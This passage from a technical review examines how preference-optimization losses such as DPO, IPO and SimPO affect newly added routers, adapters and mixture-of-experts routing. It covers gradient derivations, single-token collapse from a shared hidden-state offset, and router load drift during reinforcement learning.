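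The FusionRoute paper includes no measurements of the failure. Its appendices contain proofs, evaluation settings and three sample responses color-coded to show which expert supplied each token, but no results from a router trained the obvious way. The claim deserves some weight because it reflects the practical experience of the people who built the system, but we don't know how often the failure occurred or how bad it was.

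"Overfits" is also a slightly puzzling word here, because it usually means memorizing the training examples, and a layer of 12,000 parameters has little room to memorize 100,000 pairs. The layer seems more likely to have learned something general that lowered the preference loss and had little to do with choosing experts.

The remedy doesn't establish the cause either, because it both mixes in supervised data and takes $W$ out of the preference loss. Supervised data can stabilize DPO even without a router. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) lists DPO with an added supervised loss among methods with guarantees against over-optimization, in which the training loss keeps improving while the generated text does not. Perhaps the mixed data would have been enough with $W$ still in the preference loss.

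### How a preference gradient could reach a hard choice

The claim has a technical problem. A small change to the weights usually doesn't change which one is largest, so the derivative of a hard maximum is zero almost everywhere. If the preference loss used the same rule as text generation, $W$ would receive no gradient and could not overfit. The published loss also blocks gradients through the expert term. In the failed version, gradients must therefore have reached $W$ by some other path, which Xiong and colleagues do not specify.

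The natural candidate is the soft mixture from the supervised phase. Suppose the weights come from a softmax, which turns the layer's raw scores $s_i$ into positive numbers that sum to 1. Write $\ell_i$ for the log-probability that expert $i$ gives to the recorded token, and $\bar\ell=\sum_j w_j\ell_j$ for the weighted average. One step of gradient descent then moves each score in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s_i}=\pm\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,w_i\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$$

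with a plus sign for tokens of the preferred response and a minus sign for tokens of the rejected one. On the preferred response this agrees with the routing loss, since both raise the scores of the experts that predict the token best. On the rejected response the direction reverses, and the layer learns to favor experts that predict the token badly.

Suppose three equally weighted experts give a token log-probabilities of $-0.1$, $-1$ and $-4$, which average $-1.7$. The first expert gains the most weight if the token belongs to the preferred response, and the third gains the most if it belongs to the rejected one. Most tokens in a rejected response are ordinary, and an expert that gives ordinary tokens low probability is usually the wrong one for the text. Shifting weight to the third expert would make sense if the token were a mistake that expert would have avoided.

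Where the two responses produce similar hidden states, these pushes largely cancel, so the layer learns whatever separates preferred text from rejected text, such as style or length. It would become a detector of rejected responses, which fits Xiong and colleagues' description quite well.

It would also lower the loss sharply with only a small change in each token's probability. Consider a rejected response of 300 tokens and a margin that starts at 0. If the layer shifts towards experts that give each token a log-probability lower by 0.2, the margin rises by $0.1\times300\times0.2=6$. The loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.002, although the fourth model's predictions haven't changed and the system writes no better than before. The pair's gradient weight also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.002, so the pair now has almost no effect on the fourth model's training.

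This derivation shows that the failure can happen with a soft mixture, but not that it did. Developers can also train a hard choice by reinforcement learning, which treats each selection as an action and makes it more likely after a good outcome. *CITER* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) trains a router this way to send easy tokens to a small model and critical ones to a large model.

*Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such training to a discrete routing choice in diffusion models, which generate images or video. Every run that limited the effect of extreme rewards improved, while three of the eight runs without that step collapsed or fell below their starting score. The paper suggests that a single reward at the end is a coarse guide for a routing choice. A preference label is at least as coarse for FusionRoute, which makes a choice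 at every token and would get one comparison for hundreds of choices.

FusionRoute blocks the gradient for its expert term, and others have independently used the same remedy. *PLC-DPO* (2026) handles unreliable preference data by giving each pair weights that determine how training treats it, for example as a near-tie. These weights depend on the policy, so the method stops gradients through them to prevent one update from changing both the weights and the objective they define.

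### What the FusionRoute results measure

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks: two for mathematics, two for code and one for instruction following. The Gemma 2 models have 2 billion parameters. Collab is an earlier method that uses an external reward model to pick tokens from several models. The fine-tuned model received the same supervised and preference training as FusionRoute but has no experts.

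| System | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 0.512 | 0.398 |
| Collab | 0.502 | 0.360 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.536 | 0.394 |
| FusionRoute, routing only | 0.522 | 0.384 |
| FusionRoute, full | 0.566 | 0.426 |

The full system has the best average in both families, so the remedy is compatible with good performance. These averages don't establish that the routing layer kept selecting well, because the fourth model adds its own predictions at every token and could compensate for poor selections.

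The routing-only row comes from an ablation in which Xiong and colleagues took the system after the supervised phase and generated text from the selected expert alone. This version therefore lacks both the fourth model's corrections and the preference training. On Llama 3, the full system scored higher mainly on code, with 0.36 against 0.26 on one benchmark and 0.63 against 0.56 on the other, while the mathematics scores barely differed. This supports the value of corrections, but the ablation is less relevant than it looks because the routing layer in the weaker system was never trained with a preference loss.

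The same row does show how much selection ability the layer had to lose. Using the best expert for each benchmark would average 0.582 on Llama 3 and 0.446 on Gemma 2. Routing alone beat the best single expert by only 0.01 on Llama 3 and fell short of it on Gemma 2. At least by this measure, the layer was not a strong selector even before preference training, and a weak selector may be easier to disrupt.

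A second ablation compares the system before and after preference training, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against the fine-tuned model rose substantially, but this again measures the quality of the text. The paper's main theorem doesn't address the claim either. It proves that selecting among fixed experts cannot guarantee near-optimal responses, which limits what routing can achieve even if training goes well.

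Testing the claim requires directly measuring how often the layer selects the right expert on tokens where the experts disagree, before and after preference training. Four runs, one for each combination of whether $W$ is inside the preference loss and whether supervised data is mixed in, would separate the effects of the remedy's two halves.

### New routers that preference training did not ruin

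Two other studies trained new routers during preference fine-tuning and came away with working ones. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *MidPO*, first trained two LoRA adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model, one for safety and one for helpfulness. They then froze everything except a new router, which sets the strength of each adapter at every token:

$$o=W_0e+\alpha\,B_sA_se+\lambda\,B_hA_he$$

Here $e$ and $o$ are the layer's input and output, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are the router's weights for the safety and helpfulness adapters, each between 0 and 1. The router learned from a DPO loss with the base model as the reference. If small uncovered parts always absorb the preference signal and fail, the router should have failed badly, because no other part could absorb the signal.

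Instead, it gave the safety adapter more weight on unsafe questions and the helpfulness adapter more weight on safe ones. On a set of risky questions, its responses beat the base model's on safety 88.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% when both weights were fixed at 0.5. The figures for helpfulness were 70.3% and 56.7%. The reward models that judged the responses had also helped train the adapters. This probably inflates the figures, but it can't easily explain the difference between the learned router and fixed weights.

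This case differs from FusionRoute in several ways. The weights are soft, so gradients reach the router properly. The loss also anchors the router itself, with a penalty that pulls the safety weight towards 0 and the helpfulness weight towards 1. Qi and colleagues don't remove this penalty in their ablations. The data probably matter most. In each pair, the more helpful response wins unless it is unsafe, in which case the other one wins, so the preferences directly concern the router's choice between helpfulness and safety. FusionRoute's pairs reflect general quality, which gives the router little information about whether the next token should come from the mathematics expert or the code expert.

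Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, offer something closer to a direct test, because they compare a frozen router with a trainable one. Their policy is a weighted mixture of experts. A KL penalty ties each expert to a reference, but the router, which sets the weights $w_k(x)$, has no reference. It learns from its own cross-entropy loss with the target

$$q_k=\frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j}$$

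where $\sigma_k$ is the probability that expert $k$'s reward gives to the recorded preference. With two equally weighted experts and $\sigma=(0.9,\,0.6)$, the target is $(0.6,\,0.4)$, and the router shifts moderately towards the first. If both experts explain the preference equally well, the target equals the current weights and the router stays put. Preferences still train it, but only to the extent that they distinguish the experts.

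The experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive reviews of films and books. A linear router first learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart with about 65% accuracy. With the router frozen, sentiment scores were 0.638 for films and 0.709 for books. With the router trainable, they were 0.639 and 0.734. Ordinary DPO scored 0.603 and 0.648. The trainable router had no reference, yet it became better at identifying the type of prompt during preference training. However, its task was much simpler than FusionRoute's because it had only two experts and an easy distinction to make.

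Bohne and colleagues write that they chose the separate loss partly because optimizing the mixture's likelihood directly makes the gradients highly unstable. FusionRoute's developers similarly found that a new router has problems when it takes its gradient directly from the preference loss, and works well with a loss suited to its task.

New routers can also fail when training uses no preference loss. *Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2024) trained gates to combine frozen adapters in ordinary fine-tuning, and the gates gradually came to favor whichever adapter did well early on. In one case, one of three adapters received 68% of the weight. To counter this, the paper added a loss that rewards balance. This general tendency may explain some of the behavior seen in FusionRoute.

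### What the argument assumes and predicts

In its general form, the argument is that a small component close to the loss can lower it cheaply, and that nothing pulls the component back. This requires four things:

- A gradient from the preference loss reaches the component.
- The component can change the margin a good deal while the rest of the model stays the same.
- The change that lowers the loss differs from the change that would improve the component at its job.
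- No other loss, penalty or freezing holds the component in place.

FusionRoute's router meets all four conditions if its developers trained it through a soft mixture. The MidPO router doesn't meet the third and fourth conditions, and the router in *Mix- and MoE-DPO* learns from a separate loss, so the success of these two routers doesn't refute the argument. It does refute the simpler claim that having no reference is enough to cause failure.

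If the argument is right, plain DPO should not damage a value head, because it sends the head no gradient. A control token should be at risk when only one response in a pair opens with it, because the model can then widen the margin by changing the probability of a single token. An adapter can change the margin a lot, so it should be vulnerable without a reference. The SimPO-trained adapter of Ferrao and colleagues fits this, since its loss was low but its text was ruined.

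If this view holds for routers in general, freezing the router should prevent the failure. Results from reinforcement learning on pretrained mixture-of-experts models conflict on this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that freezing the router prevents collapse but limits what the model can learn, while *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports that a model collapsed even with its router frozen.

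The argument is weakest where it suggests that a reference would have pulled the layer back. Including the old routing layer and its chosen experts in FusionRoute's frozen copy would only subtract a fixed number from each pair's margin. That would change the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient above, which determines how heavily each pair counts, but not the term $\ell_i-\bar\ell$. On rejected text, the layer would still learn to favor the experts that predict it worst.

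## The view that the loss, not the missing reference, decides

In DPO, the frozen reference model affects how heavily a preference pair counts, but not the direction in which that pair moves the model being trained. This is true of every parameter that DPO trains, new or old, including those in FusionRoute's routing layer. On the third view, this means that the form of the loss matters more than whether a component has a counterpart in the reference model.

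### The gradient of the DPO loss

Write $\Delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ for the gap in log-probability between the winner and the loser under the policy, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same gap under the reference. The DPO margin is then $m=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{d\mathcal L}{dm}=-\sigma(-m)$$

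Because $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ doesn't depend on the trained parameters, it vanishes when we differentiate $m$. The chain rule gives the direction of a gradient descent step:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\Delta_\theta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The reference appears only as an offset inside the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, the offset can weaken the update from a pair but never reverse it. A penalty on the distance from the reference would add a separate term that points back towards the reference.

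The sigmoid weight is still important, since Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of the method without it can make the model degenerate. But the weight works by reducing the gradient from pairs whose margin is already large, and a loss can do that with or without a reference.

DPO starts every pair with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, whereas a reference-free loss of the same form starts with the policy's own gap as the margin. If the model already favors the winner and the scaled gap $\beta\Delta_\theta$ is 2, the reference-free loss gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(-2)=0.12$, while DPO gives it 0.5. If the model favors the loser by the same amount, the weights are 0.88 and 0.5. At the start of training, subtracting the reference thus increases the weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which is unexpected for an anchor.

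### A parameter that never settles

Consider a model with a single parameter $w$ that equals the margin, so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, $w$ follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{w}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w+e^{w}=t+1\quad\text{if } w(0)=0$$

$w$ is about 4.6 at time 100 and about 9.2 at time 10,000, so it takes a hundred times as long to double. It never stops growing, because the loss keeps falling towards zero as $w$ increases and has no minimum at any finite $w$. Adding a penalty on $w$ would create such a minimum.

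Now let $w$ start at 2. Without a reference, it moves 2.7 to reach 4.7 at time 100. With a reference frozen at the starting point, the margin is $w-2$, which starts at 0 and follows the original path. The parameter therefore moves 4.6 and ends at 6.6, further from its starting point than without the reference. If $w$ starts at $-2$, it moves 6.5 without a reference but only 4.6 with one. So the reference evens out how far pairs move, but it doesn't stop any of them from moving.

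A real model never gets near the limit of this process, because developers stop training after a few passes over the data, the learning rate shrinks during training, and thousands of pairs push the same weights in different directions. These restraints apply whether or not the loss contains a reference.

### How consistent preferences wear away the KL control

DPO is correctly derived from an objective with an explicit KL penalty. That penalty can only balance a finite reward, so the derivation does not seem to conflict with this view.

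Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the first of two responses. The average loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=0.8$, which gives $m=1.39$. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy's gap settles 13.9 nats above the reference's. (A nat is the unit of log-probability in natural logarithms, and adding 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.) In this case the reference does determine where the policy's gap settles, and a larger $\beta$ keeps that gap closer to the reference's.

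*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that if every annotator prefers the first response, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. The paper adds that small samples make the problem worse. If the true preference rate is 80%, three annotators will all pick the better response about half the time, and the data will look unanimous.

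Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that some public datasets have only two responses to each prompt and one label per pair, so the preference for each pair always looks unanimous. They show that the minimizers of the DPO loss are then independent of the reference for any positive $\beta$. In their account, a DPO-trained model still resembles its reference because of early stopping, weight decay, limited capacity and similar constraints.

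This result applies to a policy that can fit each pair separately. A language model shares its weights across prompts, so opposite labels on similar pairs can act like disagreement between annotators and restore some of the balance. But Hu, He and Wipf show that constraints such as shared weights break the link to the original objective. In a toy problem with three possible responses, they added the same weight decay to DPO and to the KL-penalized objective. The two methods produced almost the same policy without the decay, but the policies moved further apart as it grew.

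Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from the same penalized objective as DPO, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that its separate reward model protects it from the same weakness. In practice, reward models underfit unanimous preferences and output finite rewards. If the winner's reward is 3 higher than the loser's, then with $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy's log-probability gap between them is 30 nats larger than the reference's. That is a large change, but the KL penalty still limits it. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

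Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

In IPO, the constant $\tau$ plays the role of DPO's $\beta$. With $\tau=0.1$, the IPO loss is lowest when the policy's gap is 5 nats above the reference's, and it pulls the policy back if the gap grows larger. At that point, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ still pushes the gap wider, with a weight of 0.38. Both losses use the same two numbers from the reference, but only IPO uses them to set a finite target for the gap when preferences are unanimous. This is probably the clearest theoretical support for the third view.

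A fixed target has two drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO gives every pair the same target, however strong the underlying preference, which weakens the signal from clear-cut pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target must also be large enough to overcome the reference's bias. If the reference favors the loser by 40 nats, a policy that meets a target of 5 still favors the loser by 35.

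Like DPO, IPO measures the reference ratio only on recorded responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that this keeps both methods from handling the KL term properly, and adds an explicit KL term.

### A shared shift that hardly changes the margin

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (October 2026) report the most detailed experiments on this question in *ECHO*. They trained models to rank responses by average log-probability per token. For pairs, their loss is the SimPO loss without its target margin. Their main dataset has 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be.

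They first trained a LoRA adapter on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, almost every sample degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a token that the original model had ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary. This token received 89% of the probability that training had taken from other tokens.

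Li and colleagues trace the collapse to the final hidden state. They compare this vector before and after training at each position $t$ and split the change into two parts:

$$\Delta h_t=\bar b+r_t$$

Here $\bar b$, the common-mode offset, is the average change over all positions and responses, and $r_t$ is the remainder at position $t$. The average described nearly every response. Across prompts, the typical shift for a single response had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the overall average, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between preferred and rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

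A shift that lowers both responses' scores equally leaves their difference unchanged. Li and colleagues measured this by adding the offset $\bar b$ to the hidden states of the untrained model. In the driving run, the preferred responses lost 65.1 nats per token and the rejected ones 65.2. Across four collapsing runs, the offset lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats but changed the difference by only 0.2 to 2.7. The ranking loss depends only on this difference, as the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so it does little to correct the shift.

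The paper derives how the loss responds to such a shift. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the average gradients of the winner's and loser's scores with respect to the hidden states, a small common shift $\delta$ changes the loss according to

$$\nabla_\delta\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[a\,(g_w-g_l)\big],\qquad a=\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\Delta_\theta)\big)$$

where the gaps now use the same scores as the loss. To first order, the loss constrains the shift along only one direction, the average difference between the two gradients. A reference again enters only through the weight $a$.

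The shift does harm because the output layer turns it into a bonus for particular tokens. If $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix, the offset adds $W\bar b$ to the tokens' raw scores at every position. Eventually one token's gain exceeds the lead the original model gave its top-scoring token, and the boosted token then dominates the text. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the gain to the lead the *dose*. In 510 snapshots taken during training, no token took over most positions while its median dose was below 1. A dose above 1 was not sufficient, however, since Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters reached 2.75 and stayed nearly as fluent.

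Four interventions test whether the offset causes the collapse or merely accompanies it:

- Adding only $\bar b$ to the original model's hidden states put the collapse token on top at nearly every position. Adding only $r_t$ rarely did.
- Subtracting the offset from the hidden states used to score rejected responses, so that its growth no longer lowered those scores, prevented the collapse in the driving run.
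- Injecting the offset into an untrained model made the token dominate on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same length did not. Removing the part of the offset that favored that token only moved the collapse to another token.
- Subtracting half of $W\bar b$ from the collapsed model's token scores cut degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the offset causes the single-token collapse, but they don't show that it accounts for all the damage. After the offset was subtracted, the model wrote normal text but still didn't produce the required answer format, which it had never learned. On UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preference pairs, a run that kept the offset out of the rejected-response scores still did badly. A reward model scored its samples above the original model's on only 20% of prompts.

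Models other than Llama 2 also collapsed. Li and colleagues trained 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the basic training budget, including six within the basic budget. Twelve of the 14 settled on a single token, and two cycled through forms of the word "collision" or "crash". Of the three models that didn't collapse, two were trained for at most three times the basic budget.

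The collapse did not depend on the adapter either. Based on two earlier runs, the researchers predicted in writing that full fine-tuning of Llama 2 at a certain learning rate would collapse between steps 200 and 300. It collapsed at step 250, onto the same token as the adapter run. This counts against the idea that failure is concentrated in newly added components, because a model without any failed in the same way.

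### What adding a reference changed

Li and colleagues then compared losses on the UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives results for Llama 2, with training budgets shown as multiples of the basic budget. The last column shows the share of prompts on which a reward model rated the trained model's sample higher than the starting model's.

| Loss | Budget | Stopping margin, nats per token | Dose | Degenerate samples | Wins |
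|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, full fine-tuning | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference to the per-token loss changed almost nothing. The share of degenerate samples stayed at 99%, and the offset was nearly as long as without it. Ordinary DPO did not degenerate even with three times the training. Since both losses contain a reference, something else must explain the difference.

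Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how large a margin each loss demands before it stops pushing. A logistic loss never stops completely, so they need a cutoff. At a scaled margin of 5, the gradient weight is $\sigma(-5)=0.0067$, about 1% of its value at zero margin, and they treat this as the stopping point. The per-token loss multiplies the average log-probability by $\beta=0.12$, so it stops at

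$$\frac{5}{\beta}=\frac{5}{0.12}\approx 42\ \text{nats per token}$$

DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response. The responses average 182 tokens, so with $\beta=0.1$ the same scaled margin requires a much smaller change at each token:

$$\frac{5}{\beta\,|y|}=\frac{5}{0.1\times182}\approx 0.3\ \text{nats per token}$$

For SimPO, the target margin is added to the cutoff, which gives $(5+1)/2.5=2.4$. The cutoff of 5 is arbitrary, but a cutoff of 4 would reduce the first two figures by a fifth each, so one would still be about 150 times the other. For comparison, the original model's median lead for its top token over the eventual collapse token was 17.5 nats. In the losses with a reference, the margin is measured from the reference's gap, and an offset of a nat or two would matter little to a loss that stops at 42.

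This is good evidence that a reference inside the loss doesn't prevent collapse, but weaker evidence that the stopping margin is the full explanation. Li and colleagues also trained DPO with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003, where their formula gives a stopping margin of about 92 nats per token. In this sweep the dose passed 1 only under per-token averaging, so DPO didn't cross the threshold even at that $\beta$. Fully fine-tuned SimPO did cross it after longer training, with a stopping margin of only 2.4. The offset hardly changes the margin, so a small stopping margin can't directly limit the offset. Averaging over tokens may matter in a way the formula doesn't capture.

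The starting model and the length of training also matter. The table's SimPO runs started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues instead used the fine-tuned Llama 3 checkpoint and settings published by Meng and colleagues, SimPO won 63% of comparisons at the basic budget. At three times that budget it won only 34%, although no single token came to dominate. SimPO's earlier success on chat benchmarks is therefore compatible with a shift that does serious harm only with longer training.

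Ranking accuracy does not reveal this. Across 17 Llama 2 runs on UltraFeedback, those that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to produce worse text, with a rank correlation of $-0.78$ between accuracy and the reward model's rating of the text.

Other studies confirm that DPO can fail with its reference in place. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) varied $\beta$ for two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models. For one of them, Tulu 2, the AlpacaEval score rose from 9.4 at $\beta=0.1$ to a peak of 10.5 at 0.02, then fell to 7.9 at 0.01, and the model degenerated at 0.005. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, DPO did best near $\beta=0.02$ and lost almost all its performance at 0.002.

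Defenders of the reference can fairly reply that a small $\beta$ means a weak link to the reference, so the first view predicts failure there. But $\beta$ also sets how long the loss keeps driving updates, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

One control by Dutulescu and colleagues comes closer. They kept $\beta$ at 0.002 and the reference unchanged, but multiplied the contribution of every rejected token by 0.489. This change alone recovered much of the lost stability and gave an average score of 45.7. Their full method, which weights each token separately, reached 47.8.

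*ECHO* suggests why such a crude change might work. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 10, the ordinary DPO margin doesn't change. With the rejected term scaled by 0.489, the margin changes by $\beta(-10+0.489\times10)=-5.1\beta$, so the loss rises when both probabilities fall together. Dutulescu and colleagues didn't measure hidden states, so this link between the two studies is a conjecture.

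Ferrao and colleagues suspect that their SimPO-trained adapter produced garbled text because it was trained without a KL penalty. The comparison in *ECHO* is also relevant here. An actual KL penalty might have helped, but subtracting reference log-probabilities inside the same per-token loss might well have changed little.

### Where a reference still matters

The gradient argument applies to a reference inside a logistic loss, not to a direct KL penalty, which does pull the policy back toward the reference.

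In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show how much this can matter in reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. One set of runs subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, while the other replaced the penalty with a bonus for entropy (variety in the model's output), which needs no reference.

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the penalized runs stayed stable, but without the reference all three models over-optimized the reward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at a twentieth of that rate and ended up no better than before training. The smallest model was stable at a tenth of that rate, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero, so the lower learning rate, not the bonus, probably explains the result. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting with a single random seed, and the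 results don't follow model size in any simple way.

The reference can be useful even as an offset. Suppose the winner has 300 tokens, the loser has 200, and the starting model gives each token a log-probability of $-1$. The winner then trails by 100 nats because it is longer. With $\beta=0.1$, a loss on summed log-probabilities with no reference starts at a margin of $-10$ and keeps pushing until the gap has moved by 150 nats. DPO subtracts the initial gap, so it stops after 50. SimPO avoids the problem by averaging over tokens, and Çağatan and Akgün describe SimPO's fixed target margin as a substitute for the margin that a reference adapts to each pair.

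This may be why the reference helped in a more controlled comparison by Liu, Liu and Cohan. They kept the DPO formula and changed only its reward. Neither of their alternatives, one of which drops the reference, beat DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$. So a reference can improve the trained model even if it isn't what prevents collapse.

*ECHO* didn't test separately added modules, which is the larger gap in the case for the third view. Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and full models but no routers, value heads or new tokens, and they mostly used one random seed per setting. Their results apply most directly to adapters, which act on the same hidden states.

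The Llama 2 results may transfer poorly to a router. DPO's small stopping margin protected Llama 2 because a collapse token had to overcome a lead of many nats, and a change of 0.3 nats per token was far too small to do that. A router that scores two experts almost equally needs only a tiny change to switch between them. In the FusionRoute example, choosing experts that were worse by 0.2 nats per token raised the margin by 6, past DPO's stopping point of 5.

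## Do routers drift more than the rest of the model?

A small change can switch a router from one expert to another, so the router could drift further than the layers around it, even under a loss that hardly changes the generated text.

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on pretrained mixture-of-experts language models, whose routers are not new components. The studies usually use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. None of their stated reinforcement learning objectives includes a KL penalty against a frozen reference model, so they show only what a router does when nothing in the loss ties the model to its starting point.

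Researchers use "router drift" to mean several different things. It can mean that the router's weights change during training, or that its choices change while its weights stay fixed, because the hidden states it receives have changed. It can also mean that two copies of the same router route the same input differently because of rounding errors. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from mixing up these meanings.

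### How top-k routing can feed its own collapse

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router turns a token's hidden state $h$ into one score $s_i$ per expert, and only the $K$ experts with the highest scores process the token. Call this set $S$. In Qwen3 models, the layer then computes its output $o$ as

$$o=\sum_{i\in S}g_i\,E_i(h),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}}$$

where $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$. With $K=2$ and scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, the first two experts get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The third misses out by 0.1 and contributes nothing.

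Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive how the loss $\mathcal L$ changes the scores in such a layer. In one step of gradient descent, each chosen score moves in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s_i}=g_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

$u_i$ measures how much slightly increasing the weight on expert $i$'s output would lower the loss, and $\bar u$ is its weighted average over the chosen experts. The formula has the same form as FusionRoute's for a soft mixture, but includes only the chosen experts. An expert outside $S$ gets no direct gradient from this token for its score or its parameters.

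Collapse can reinforce itself. The experts that the router picks most often get the most training, so they improve, which makes the router more likely to pick them again. *Robust Experts* (2025), a study of image classifiers, calls the result the dying expert phenomenon.

An expert that the router has not been choosing can still be selected later. The updates to the chosen experts' scores sum to zero, so when one score rises, another falls, and the third expert in the example may overtake the second. But the third expert has had less training, so it may soon fall behind again.

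Chance early in training therefore has a large effect on which experts a router selects. *VER* (2025) reports that the router in a vision model for robots settled on a set of experts before the larger network had learned anything useful. The set was essentially arbitrary and depended on the random seed. Activating all the experts at first and gradually reducing their number made the selection more consistent across ten seeds. A router that developers add just before preference training still has to go through this early stage, which a pretrained router has already completed.

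The usual remedy is a *load-balancing loss*, an extra term that penalizes uneven use of the experts. The version from the Switch Transformer, an early large mixture-of-experts model, is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{bal}}=c\,M\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i\,P_i$$

where $M$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the selections in a batch, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it, and $c$ is a small coefficient. With four experts in equal use, the loss is $c$. If one expert has 70% of both the selections and the probability, and the others have 10% each, the loss is $2.08c$. The shares $f_i$ are counts and have no gradient, so the loss acts by lowering the probability of the experts that are already busy.

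The balancing loss anchors only each expert's total load. If two equally loaded experts swapped all their tokens, the loss would not change, even though each token would go to an expert that had not been trained on it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also note in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* that a strong balancing loss can interfere with the main objective's gradient. Some developers instead adjust a bias on each expert's score, add noise to the scores, or cap the number of tokens an expert may process.

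### A trainable router that lost its balance in 20 steps

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) contains the clearest experiment on a router's own drift. The larger of its two models has about a trillion parameters, and the router in each mixture-of-experts layer picks 8 of 384 experts per token. The paper compares two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in whether the router is trainable or frozen. Each step used about 25,000 responses. The stated objective has no KL term to a reference and no load-balancing term.

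They tracked the experts' load at one layer. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the load divided by its average. A cold expert is one that receives less than a tenth of the average load.

| Load at layer 9 | Trainable router, start | Trainable router, step 20 | Frozen router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.78 | 2.0 | about 0.7 |
| Busiest expert, relative to average | 6× | 16× | about 5.5× |
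| Cold experts | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

The average expert processes 8/384 of the tokens, or about 2%. The busiest expert's share rose from an eighth of all tokens to a third, while the number of cold experts rose from about two to more than eighty.

The router's weights may have drifted, or the rest of the model may have changed so much that even an unchanged router would have distributed tokens unevenly. To find out which, the developers took the model from step 20 and restored only its router weights to their values from before reinforcement learning. The load returned almost to its initial balance, and the benchmark scores stayed the same.

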